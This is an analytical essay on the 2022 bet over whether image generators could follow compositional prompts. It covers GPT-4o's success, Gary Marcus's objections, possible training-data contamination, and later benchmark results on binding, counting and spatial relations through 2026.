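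Getting all five pictures right on the first try was stronger evidence of reliability than the bet required. If every prompt had the same per-image success rate p, the chance of five correct pictures in a row would be p⁵, which is below 5% for any p under 55%. GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was therefore probably above 55%, compared with DALL-E 3's 22% in Surge's test. Looking back, Alexander thought the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which he described as "blundering about" and getting some scenes right by coincidence.

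Alexander gave the model's release date as May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), dated 25 March, announced the feature for both paying and free ChatGPT users from that day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, recalled that OpenAI had shown examples of such pictures when it announced GPT-4o in May 2024, then took more than ten months to release the feature. Alexander may have confused the two dates. Both fall before the deadline, so the mistake doesn't affect the bet. The generator that won the bet clearly had been public for about ten weeks. In May 2022 Alexander had expected such problems to go away after a few months of research, but that took almost three years.

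### How GPT-4o makes a picture

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were diffusion models, which refine the whole picture in steps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes 4o image generation as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If y is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of the picture, the model works with

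P(x₁, …, xₙ | y) = P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | x₁, y) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y).

Language models write sentences in the same way, so one network can handle both words and pictures, without the handover between models that earlier systems needed. DALL-E 2 passed the caption through CLIP, which lost track of which property belonged to which object. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT wrote a description and sent it to a separate image generator. In 4o, the model that reads the conversation also helps make the picture.

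OpenAI hinted at the rest of the design in a sample image, a generated photograph of a woman writing on a whiteboard. The text on the board proposes modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer". It lists drawbacks, including that the amount of computation does not adapt to the task, and suggests that the transformer should work with compressed representations and pass them to a powerful decoder. A diagram shows tokens going into a transformer, then a diffusion stage, then pixels. If the board describes 4o, the language model determines the content of the image and a diffusion model renders it. But OpenAI presented the text as part of a prompt and did not say that the released system works this way.

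OpenAI was more explicit about training. It trained the model on images and text together, so that it learned how pictures relate to one another as well as to language, and then applied "aggressive post-training". Post-training is further training after the main phase, often on selected examples or human ratings. OpenAI said that 4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects where other systems struggled with 5 to 8, and that it bound objects more tightly to their traits and relations. Its example was a grid of sixteen items that included an orange cat in a black baseball cap and a blue and white giraffe. OpenAI selected its samples by a rule much like the one in the bet, since the grid is labeled "Best of 5" and other samples are labeled as the best of eight or about sixteen.

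Google's Parti already drew images in sequence in 2022. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* compares GPT-4o's method with Parti's, but warns that its analysis rests partly on assumptions. Parti passed only two of Alexander's prompts, by his own generous count, so the autoregressive method can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o's success. Gabriel Goh, who led the image work at OpenAI, has speculated that the method helps with binding and with written text. OpenAI has not published the model's size or tests that would separate the effects of size, joint training and post-training.

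The result therefore fits several of the 2022 predictions. Gwern had expected that connecting a real language model to an image generator would fix much of the trouble, and 4o goes further by making the language model part of the generator. Alexander had expected a larger model of much the same design, which describes 4o less accurately. Marcus had thought systems would need a step that builds a grammatical tree, and OpenAI describes no such step.

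### Deeper patterns, and a fox with too much to hold

Alexander used the win to argue that real understanding differs in depth from the "mere pattern-matching" that skeptics often attribute to AI. To give an example that is not his, a system might learn the shallow pattern that lipstick belongs on human faces, or the deeper one that "wearing lipstick" can describe whatever noun comes before it, even a fox. In his view, people call it real understanding once a system matches patterns as deep as those people can match. He admits that this isn't quite right, because humans are still much better at a certain form of mental agency, but he regards that too as a difference in degree.

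As evidence, he writes that whenever people have named something AI could never do without real understanding, AI has gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. This is a good reason to distrust the next such claim, but a weaker reason to accept his definition, because somebody could expect AI to do every such task and still think that understanding involves more than completing tasks. He also chose the cases himself and gives only a few.

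Alexander then described a failure from one of his own prompts. He asked 4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with the headline "I WON MY THREE YEAR AI BET". He also asked for a raven with a key in its mouth on the fox's shoulder. The model put the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

His explanation was that the model resembles a person who hears a long request once and tries to keep it in working memory. He compared this to mental arithmetic, where he thinks people and AI systems can both multiply two-digit numbers but fail at three digits. He expected the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. He said he couldn't prove this, and he himself raised the objection that the model can access the prompt the whole time.

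A simpler explanation, that the model has a small chance of getting each detail wrong, may be enough. The fox prompt has about twelve conditions, counting the objects, the colour, the headline and the relations. A model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole picture right only 54% of the time. It would fail more often on longer prompts even with a perfect memory. Alexander's account also predicts that each detail becomes less reliable as the prompt grows. Someone could test this by asking for a raven with a key in its mouth, first alone and then among ten other requests, and comparing the success rates. Alexander reported only one picture, which isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

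Short prompts also fail. Several readers could not get a clock showing any time other than about ten past ten, the time on most clocks in advertisements. One reader asked for 4:50, and the model changed the numbers on the dial instead of moving the hands. That request contains little to remember, but the familiar picture seems to influence the output more than the words do. Alexander gave the same explanation for the earlier trouble with lipstick on foxes.

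Alexander conceded that a smart human "can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt". Several readers thought he had conceded too much, because a person would also make mistakes with a prompt of ten thousand words. One reader cited the distinction in linguistics between competence, what people could do in principle, and performance, what they manage in practice. If Alexander is right about working memory, 4o's errors are failures of performance. But that defence could excuse almost any error, unless a model stops making the error when it has more time and a chance to check its work.

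Vitor was not persuaded on the larger question and thought that following several instructions at once was still one of the main struggles of current systems. Vitor had recently asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to add a small feature to a program. Claude explained its changes clearly but returned a script that was about half as long and did not run. Vitor saw this as another form of the same weakness, because nearly all of the original program should have stayed unchanged.

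### Marcus grants the bet and disputes the rest

Marcus replied the day after Alexander's post. He agreed that Alexander had won and that 4o was "markedly better than DALL-E 2". He had asked 4o for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and it drew the scene correctly.

Marcus rejected the first sentence of Alexander's post, which describes the wager as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality" by June 2025. He called this a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim (here, success on five prompts) and then takes credit for a much larger one (mastery). He is right about the wording, because the 2022 terms don't mention mastery. But Alexander ended the same post with 4o's failed attempt at the fox, so he is very unlikely to have meant that 4o could follow any prompt.

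Marcus said that it took him less than an hour to find half a dozen failures. His main example asked for five characters on a stage, from left to right:

- a person with one arm
- a dog with five legs
- a bear with three heads
- a child carrying a donkey
- a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels

4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. The model also misread its own picture when Marcus asked about the mistakes.

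All three errors are wrong numbers of parts. Marcus reported no swaps of the sort DALL-E 2 would have made, such as the donkey carrying the child or the dog getting the extra heads. Whether the errors count as failures of composition depends on the definition. In the linguists' sense they do, since anyone who knows what "three", "heads" and "bear" mean can work out the phrase. But they differ from the swapped hats and lipstick of 2022, and the bet did not test for them.

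Four failures are too few to show how often the model fails on this prompt. A generator that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance of failing four times in a row. One that succeeds 10% of the time has a 66% chance of doing so, but it would still have a 65% chance of passing under the best-of-ten rule. Alexander had one success per prompt and Marcus had four failures on one prompt, and neither reported enough pictures to measure a success rate precisely.

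Marcus also objected to generalizing from some prompts to all of them, which he called a textbook fallacy of composition. But generalizing from a sample can be reasonable, as it is in polling. The problem with Alexander's sample is that it was small, he wrote all of it himself, and four of its five scenes combine a person with an animal. Marcus's deliberately hard prompts have the opposite bias. They refuted a claim of mastery, but they can't show how often an ordinary user would be disappointed.

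His other methodological point came from the psychologist John R. Anderson, who argued in the 1970s that very different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. Whether an image of a fox matches the prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the system produced it.

### The old failures, tried again

Two weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, Marcus had tried the prompts from his 2022 essay on Google's new Imagen 4. All four pictures it drew for a horse riding an astronaut were wrong, and it also failed on the Berkeley laboratory's stack of coloured blocks. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, did better on some of the old examples but failed on a new one, a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right that shows twenty past three. When Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew the tree growing out of the monkey, identified the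 error, and then repeated it.

In June 2025, whether an image generator could follow compositional prompts depended heavily on the system. According to Marcus, Google's latest model, Imagen 4, still failed at a task that ChatGPT completed in slightly altered form for a reader a few weeks later.

*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) provides the best comparison over time. In July 2025 Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, repeated 17 prompts that he had tried in November 2024. ChatGPT had three attempts at each prompt, and Davis described what was wrong after each failed attempt. It failed on four prompts, down from eleven in November. It now drew a rabbit with four ears, a violin with no bridge and a white bicycle with green wheels.

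Davis used ChatGPT-4o both times, but its image generator changed between the two tests. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the new generator replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default in March. The drop from eleven failures to four therefore mostly reflects the difference between DALL-E 3 and 4o's own image generator. Davis judged the pictures himself and had no reason to favor the model.

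The remaining failures are informative:

- An airplane with eagle's wings kept its ordinary wings as well.
- A coffee cup with many holes was full of coffee, which would have run out.
- A bicycle with orange pedals showed only one of them, even after Davis asked for both.
- A bicycle without wheels had a broken chain.

Davis then added a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and the image failed too. His first complaint was that nobody could have pedalled the bicycle.

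Only the airplane is clearly a failure to combine the things in the prompt. Most of the other failures concern how a cup or a bicycle works. DALL-E 2 had failed at both kinds of task, and 4o had improved much more at combining things. This gives some support to Vitor's original diagnosis. By July 2025 it still looked plausible that generators lacked an internal model of the world, but their success with simple scenes had seriously weakened the claim that they needed one for composition.

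Readers of Astral Codex Ten ran their own informal trials, mostly of one or two pictures. One reader changed the Berkeley prompt to a purple sphere on a red prism on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, and ChatGPT drew it correctly. It also drew a horse riding a cowboy, after suggesting a scene for the reader's approval. It made many errors with the woman and the watch. When asked for a rose bush "on top of" a dog, it drew the bush growing out of the dog until the reader explained the difference. The reader used the free version of ChatGPT and wasn't sure which model had answered.

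Another reader gave o3 five of Marcus's examples with an added instruction to plan and think carefully, and it got three right on its first attempt. This weakly supports Alexander's idea that planning would help, but the reader gave no results for the same prompts without the instruction.

### Could the prompts have been in the training data?

Marcus said he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because generative models can memorize anything and a company can make training data to fix any known problem.

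The first is by accident, since web pages about the bet, including pictures, may have ended up in the training data. Alexander thought this could hardly have helped, because as far as he knew only AIs had ever drawn the scenes, and a written discussion doesn't show a model what a fox in lipstick looks like. A reader pointed out that 4o learns from text and images together, so a comment explaining that the fox wears the lipstick might help. Alexander replied that grammar had never been the main obstacle. The published pictures were also mostly wrong, so a model that learned from them with the original prompts as captions would have learned to leave the lipstick off.

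The second way is deliberate. Marcus suggested that companies could produce variants of well-known prompts using "large armies of subcontractors". Post-training would have been a natural stage for OpenAI to do this. Alexander doubted he was important enough for anyone to bother. Some readers thought it quite likely that people at OpenAI had heard of the bet, but neither view is evidence that the company did this.

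OpenAI's training records would settle the matter, but they aren't public. A test could instead compare the five prompts with new ones of the same length and difficulty, written by someone else and kept secret until the test. If 4o got 95% of pictures right for the public prompts and 70% for the secret ones, about 35 independent pictures of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Alexander wrote that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, but neither he nor Marcus published counts.

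What people did publish were successes on altered prompts. A reader proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and Alexander posted a link to a picture that the reader found convincing. Another reader made a stained-glass elephant with mascara. How much these prove depends on what kind of contamination one has in mind:

| What the model learned in training | The bet's own prompts | Same pattern, new nouns | Different combination |
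|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five scenes | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Many scenes with the same pattern | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| A broad ability to combine things | Right | Right | Usually right |

The diver with the rabbit makes it unlikely that 4o had just memorized the five scenes. It is weak evidence against Marcus's broader suspicion, because a company making variants of the fox prompt would produce scenes of a person holding an animal that wears make-up. A better test would reverse the roles and ask for a fox holding an astronaut who is wearing lipstick.

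Some evidence comes from combinations other than those in the bet. The frisbee and the basketball were Marcus's own example, and the violin without a bridge has nothing in common with the bet's prompts. Davis's prompts were also public, most of them since 2022, so OpenAI could in principle have trained on them. But if it had been working through lists of published failures, it should have fixed the airplane with eagle's wings, which is on the same list as the rabbit with four ears. A broad improvement explains these results more easily than a series of patches, although OpenAI could also have patched the best-known prompts.

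Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the results. He wrote that the system succeeds on prompts people have discussed before and does less well on new ones, which suggests that it isn't robust. But his new prompts were also much harder than the old ones, and difficulty alone could account for the gap. The stage scene has five characters, each with an abnormal number of parts or an unlikely burden to carry, and Marcus was looking for failures when he wrote it. To show that novelty matters, he would have needed new prompts no harder than the fox with lipstick.

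### A prediction for the end of 2027

Marcus closed with an open letter that congratulated Alexander and asked, "Want another bet?" He predicted that people would still easily find counterexamples like his at the end of 2027, because of the built-in limitations of large language models.

Alexander ended his post by inviting people who disagreed with him about working memory to bet. Two readers made offers, but nobody appears to have publicly accepted either. One offered $25 that no model would be able to generate an image of a man in a suit, bent over and reaching behind his calves for a baseball, by the end of 2028. The other offered $100 that the best generator in 2028 would still fail if a prompt contained enough conditions, and was willing to cap the number at a million. A third reader declined the second bet, saying the claim was obviously true.

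Marcus's prediction has a similar weakness, because he did not say who would look for the counterexamples, for how long, or what would count as easy. If a system got 99% of a determined tester's prompts right, a hundred prompts would still produce at least one failure 63% of the time, but six or more failures less than 0.1% of the time. Half a dozen failures, which Marcus found in under an hour in 2025, would therefore be a usable standard if both sides fixed the number of prompts and chose a neutral judge.

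A year before the deadline, the anecdotes support Marcus more on parts and numbers than on relations. Willison (2026) described a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0, a successor to 4o's generator, in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, as prompted, but the astronaut has prehensile toes. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked the same system for a spider without its left front leg, but it removed a different leg.

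## What wider tests of relations, binding and counting show, 2023 to 2026

The bet covered five prompts, none of which involved counting or left and right. Researchers have since tested image generators on hundreds or thousands of prompts at a time. By 2025 the best generators followed almost all short prompts about one or two objects and their colours, numbers and positions, so the bet's outcome holds for simple scenes well beyond Alexander's list. Their success rate falls steeply when a prompt combines seven or more conditions, and they are worse at counting and spatial relations than at binding.

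### How a program checks a picture

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks leave the judging to software. GenEval, a set of 553 prompts from 2023, became the usual starting point. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe how its software works:

1. An object detector, trained on a collection of everyday photographs called COCO, finds the objects in the picture and draws a box around each.
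2. For colours, the program masks the background inside a box and has CLIP pick the colour of what remains.
3. For positions, it compares the coordinates of two boxes, which must not overlap too much.

CLIP's trouble with word order does little harm here because it is given one object at a time, but other errors are harder to avoid. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two bounding boxes overlap. Objects with holes cause errors in the colour check because the background shows through. One generator correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms and birds are mostly in the sky.

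T2I-CompBench, the other early standard, now has an extended version with 8,000 prompts. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) lists its eight equal groups: colour, shape, texture, two-dimensional positions, three-dimensional positions, other relations, numbers, and complex scenes. According to *CoBind* (2026), the benchmark also uses object detection for two-dimensional positions and counts, and adds depth estimates for relations such as "behind". Some prompts in the original version are impossible to judge. Kamath and colleagues cite one, written by a language model, about the "rich, complex flavors" of an aged wine.

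A newer method puts questions to a vision model, a program that answers questions about pictures. *TIFA* (2023) introduced a set of 4,000 prompts with 25,000 prepared questions. For a red cube on a blue cube, the questions might be whether there are two cubes, what colour the top one is, and so on. Kamath and colleagues refined this into a score they call Soft-TIFA. If the vision model gives probability pᵢ to the right answer on question i, a picture with n conditions scores

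(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

One of their prompts asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. A generator drew the wrong number of each but got everything else right. The vision model gave the two correct counts almost no probability and the other five answers 0.99 each. The plain average of the seven probabilities is 0.71, but the formula gives 0.01.

The formula still scores pictures more leniently than a person would. If one of seven answers has a probability of 5% and the other six have 100%, the picture scores 0.65, although a strict judge would fail it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generator averages 44.6 on this score, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures.

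Vision models also make mistakes. They accepted actions such as "chasing" about half as often as people did, 31% against 65%. They also struggle with counting. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) asked a vision model 117 difficult questions about generated pictures, many of them on counting, and it agreed with people on only 68%. When the model first had to draw a box or guide line on each piece of evidence, confirm that the mark was in the right place and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary script, agreement rose to 92%.

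### Short prompts

A checker that works well on one generation of pictures can fail on the next. When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgment on 83% of images. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues rechecked it against more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight generators. People judged 42.5% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, to be correct, compared with 93.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Gemini's figure was 96.7% when a language model had first expanded the prompts.

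GenEval's software scored the older model at 44.8% and the newer one at 75.4%, both without expanded prompts. It therefore missed about two fifths of the improvement. *EPIC* (2026) found the same sort of error in a later system. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that the software had marked as failures and reversed some of the results for colours, counts and positions.

Each generator made one picture per prompt, so the figures from human raters are per-image success rates, a much stricter standard than the bet's best-of-ten rule. But the prompts are easier than Alexander's, with at most two named objects, no more than four of anything, and never a number combined with a position.

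The available figures for the generator that won the bet come from the unreliable software. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) gives GPT Image 1, the version of 4o's generator that OpenAI sells to developers, 85% on counting, 75% on position and 61% on giving two objects the right colours. These figures are probably too low, and the colour score may be the furthest off because the software has trouble with colours. In the same table, two well-known generators from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, score only 34% and 22% on position. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to software error alone.

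### Binding, relations and counting

Image generators were close to the maximum score on GenEval, so Kamath and colleagues built a harder set of 800 prompts, GenEval 2. The prompts combine 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six positions, three actions and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random. Human judges checked each condition separately in pictures for half of the prompts. The table shows the percentage of conditions of each kind that the pictures met when the prompts had not been expanded.

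| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Actions | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 55 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 92 | 70 | 56 | 40 | 52 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 88 | 68 | 44 | 37 | 56 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 99 | 86 | 71 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 99 | 91 | 87 | 70 | 70 |

Every skill improved a great deal in three years. The "attributes" column is the closest measure of binding, since many of the errors there gave an object a property meant for another. The best model scored 91% on it, so mistakes like giving the lipstick to the astronaut had become fairly rare but had not disappeared. Errors in position and number still occurred three times in ten.

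The bet's prompts mostly tested the generators' stronger skills. They asked for people holding, riding or looking at things, and for accessories on the right wearer. The hardest positions were the bell on the tail and the key in the mouth, which were also among the last details generators got right. A list that included "five foxes to the left of three astronauts" might have kept the bet open longer. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives the correct number of objects in specified colours as its example of what generators often miss.

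### What happens as conditions accumulate

GenEval 2 has 100 prompts for each number of conditions from three to ten, and people judged about 50 pictures from each generator at each number. The next table gives the percentage of pictures that met every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of all conditions, and the last column gives the percentage of pictures that would meet every condition if each one independently had an 84.4% chance of being met.

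| Conditions | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Expected at 84.4% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| 4 | 28 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 26 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 31 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Gemini's results closely match the simple calculation up to six conditions, then fall below it. At ten conditions, two of fifty pictures were right, while the calculation predicts nine. If the calculation were right, a result this low would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

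The difficulty of the individual parts doesn't fully explain the results on the longer prompts. One prompt describes "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". If each part succeeded at Gemini's average rate for its skill, the whole picture would be right about 22% of the time. Individual details therefore seem to become less reliable as a prompt grows, as one would expect from Alexander's comparison with working memory. But memory isn't the only possible cause, because a crowded scene also has smaller objects and more chances to give a colour to the wrong one.

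The best-of-ten rule would hide much of this decline. A generator that gets 4% of pictures right still has about a one in three chance of getting at least one right in ten tries.

Newer generators already seem close to the maximum score on the easier part of GenEval 2. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, a successor to FLUX.1-dev, averaged at least 0.95 on the automatic score for 150 of the test's 800 prompts. On the original GenEval, a generator came close to the maximum after only about a year. FLUX.1-dev, released in August 2024, got 95% of the pictures right by human judgment when the prompts were expanded.

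### DALL-E 3 on relations, negation and numbers

DALL-E 3, which passed two of the bet's five prompts in Surge's test, also did poorly on some very short prompts. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) tested it in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, using the method that two of them had used on DALL-E 2. For most tests they told ChatGPT not to rewrite the prompts.

For seven physical relations between everyday objects, such as a potato under a spoon, participants accepted the pictures 45% of the time on average, compared with 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. Acceptance was highest for "near", perhaps because so many arrangements satisfy it, and lowest for "under" and "tied to". The 2025 repeat of the DALL-E 2 experiment had found much higher agreement for DALL-E 3, above 80% for some relations. Leaving the prompts unexpanded may explain part of the difference.

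Agreement fell from about 75% when the prompt asked for one object to 9% when it asked for six. In a follow-up, twelve object detectors estimated the counts for requests of up to 96 objects. DALL-E 3 generally drew too many objects when asked for fewer than about 48.

Negation was the weakest of the three. Given prompts such as "something that is not a sheep", DALL-E 3 usually drew a sheep, and participants accepted only 12% of the pictures for such prompts. Letting ChatGPT rewrite the prompts raised this to 41%. The rewriting worked when ChatGPT replaced the unwanted object with another, such as a potato with an apple, but it made such replacements only about 13% of the time. In 71% of cases, it still named the unwanted object while suggesting others, and DALL-E 3 often drew everything mentioned.

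Conwell and colleagues also tested a more structured system, in which GPT-4 planned a layout with a labelled box for each object and a version of Stable Diffusion filled it in. Agreement on relations was only 29%. For a blanket covering a potato, the plan put a small potato box inside a large blanket box, and the generator drew the potato on top, consistent with that plan. Flat boxes cannot show that one object hides another. Adding explicit structure therefore does not necessarily help, though this system also used a different image generator from DALL-E 3.

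Newer models do much better on prompts that specify positions or numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got positions and numbers up to seven right 70% of the time, in longer prompts than any in the DALL-E 3 study. Neither version of GenEval includes negation, the third kind of prompt, so their results don't show whether it has improved as much. Improvement is likely where a language model rewrites the prompt, because current language models can easily replace "not a sheep" with some other object.

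### The image models of late 2026

Popular rankings of image models measure taste as much as accuracy, because they are based on people's votes. A voter may well prefer a beautiful picture with six flamingos to a dull one with the seven in the prompt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 took the top two places in September 2026 in the Image Arena of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where people vote between two pictures. A separate site called Arena also ranks models by blind votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image list at number 11 in late November, the highest place for a Chinese model.

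Hu and colleagues tested GPT Image 2.5 and its main rivals, though not Seedream 5.5, on 801 prompts chosen to be extremely hard. One is for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The prompts average 199 words. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes some easy checks, such as whether it shows dice at all, and then meets every hard condition. The last row of the table is for a language model that wrote a program to draw the scene.

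| Model | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Contrary to common sense | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 17.1 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 10.4 | 9.9 | 24.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT Image 2.5 (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 38.4 | 40.5 |

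These scores don't measure how often an ordinary request fails. GPT Image 2, the predecessor of GPT Image 2.5, scored 10.2% on this test but 74.6% on GenExam, a set of drawing tasks from school and university subjects. The test also has no separate category for binding. The 91% that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached in 2025 is a better guide to binding, though the best models of 2026 probably do better.

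The way Hu and colleagues chose the prompts also distorts some comparisons. They drafted about 1,600 tasks with the help of a language model, tried many of them on five generators, and dropped those that the five handled well. GPT Image 2 was one of the five and GPT Image 2.5 was not, so some of the newer model's lead comes from the selection. Davis had found the same flaw in Alexander's language-model test in 2022. GPT Image 1 was not among the five either, so the rise from its score of 5.2 to the 14.9 of GPT Image 2.5, its third successor, is a fairer measure of progress. The selection may also explain why Nano Banana Pro, another model outside the five, beats GPT Image 2 by so much. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 scores higher than Nano Banana Pro for following the prompt, 65.9 against 61.3, on Qwen-Image-Bench, whose prompts imitate real design work.

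Small gaps in single categories mean little. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT Image 2.5 a second time, its total score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2, but its score on scenes that contradict common sense fell from 23.0 to 18.4.

They also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT Image 2.5, which raised the overall score from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain came on tasks that require working something out first, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. For example, if the rewritten prompt lists the face of each die, the generator no longer has to find 23 numbers that add up to 131. Scores also roughly doubled for text inside the picture, from 30.4 to 62.2, and for quantity and precision, from 13.2 to 24.3. On spatial tasks the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. In 2022 Marcus had argued that the fault lay in the step from words to picture, because the right wording could get the right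 drawing. That still fits the dice task, but this rewriting did not help with hard spatial scenes.

GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a web page whose code draws the picture. A loop that runs 35 times draws 35 objects, and the program can calculate where each one goes. This is roughly the kind of explicit structure Marcus wanted, although a neural network writes it. Even so, the drawings met all the hard conditions in only two tasks out of five. They were also less attractive than GPT Image 2.5's, scoring 4.6 out of 10 for aesthetics against 5.5.

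### Memorised combinations or general ability

A generator might draw an astronaut on a horse because it can combine any rider with any mount, or because its training data contained many astronauts on horses. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) investigated this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training data were public. They searched about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". They then chose about 769 combinations that could be drawn, generated one picture of each, and had five Surge AI raters score how well it matched. They converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

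Combinations that appeared more often in the captions tended to produce better pictures. Among combinations whose reverse never appeared, each tenfold increase in frequency was associated with a 0.31 rise in the score, after controlling for how common the individual words were. Of the 26 combinations that appeared more than a hundred times, 18 produced a good picture. Combinations that never appeared usually produced poor pictures.

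Lovering and Pavlick found that pictures of an unseen combination were only slightly worse when its reverse was more common, and the effect was not statistically significant. This gives little support to a popular explanation for failures on "a horse riding an astronaut", which is that the familiar scene crowds out its reverse. Pictures suffered more when the subject of the prompt was something that usually appears as an object. For example, captions rarely describe a ball chasing anything, so "ball chasing a dog" would be hard even if no caption described a dog chasing a ball.

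The study found correlations and did not alter the training data, so it can't rule out that common scenes are easier to draw. Conwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in DALL-E 3. Its pictures matched a prompt better when phrases from the prompt, such as "under a spoon", were common in Google's collection of digitised books (a correlation of 0.43). OpenAI has not published DALL-E 3's training data, and books are a rough substitute for captions.

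However, GenEval 2 offers some evidence that generators can compose unfamiliar scenes. Its vocabulary allows more than 100 million different prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", so no generator can have seen more than a small share of these scenes. The generators tested also came out before Kamath and colleagues published their prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image still got about one in five prompts right when they had seven or eight conditions, and more than half when they had three or four. It must have been combining parts it had learned separately, at least some of the time. It could do this across many subjects, but it almost never succeeded with ten conditions.

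Later scores on the same benchmark are weaker evidence, because developers can now train for it. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), for example, describes building 50,000 practice prompts for GenEval 2 while keeping the official 800 for the final test. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a model trained on thousands of similar prompts may do less well when somebody phrases a request differently.

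An image generator has now drawn the best-known reversed scene, a horse riding an astronaut, at least once. After DALL-E 3 came out, Marcus asked it for this scene, adding a bowl of cherries to avoid repeating the famous wording, and got no correct picture. In April 2026, Willison posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that correctly showed a horse riding an astronaut, the astronaut riding a pelican, and the pelican riding a bicycle. The model also added an unrequested road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The horse riding an astronaut and the pelican riding a bicycle were both already popular tests, so the training data may well have included examples of each, but it is much less likely to have included all four stacked together. This is only one picture, and Willison does not mention how many attempts it took.

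None of these tests separates memory from general ability in the commercial models of 2026, because the companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't count how often a scene occurs in it. Lovering wrote in a note added to the web version of the 2023 paper that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model directly for pictures that match the prompt, has apparently helped newer generators to generalise. Lovering still expected the dependence on training data to persist in a less obvious form.

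## Platform questions on image and video milestones, 2019 to 2026

People were forecasting AI-generated images and video years before researchers built benchmarks such as GenEval. Few of the questions were directly about composition. One exception was the question on the Alexander–Vitor bet, which resolved No after Metaculus users had put it at 90%. Most of the others were about video length, model size, or product release dates. Several were hard to resolve because the technology or the market changed in ways their wording didn't cover.

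### Two minutes of video and a bigger DALL-E

Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* opened on 2 September 2019. The video had to be at least 256 by 256 pixels, about 3% of the pixels in a high-definition frame. Seventy-four people had made forecasts when the question closed at the end of 2021. Their median date was 29 January 2023, and the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2022 to December 2023.

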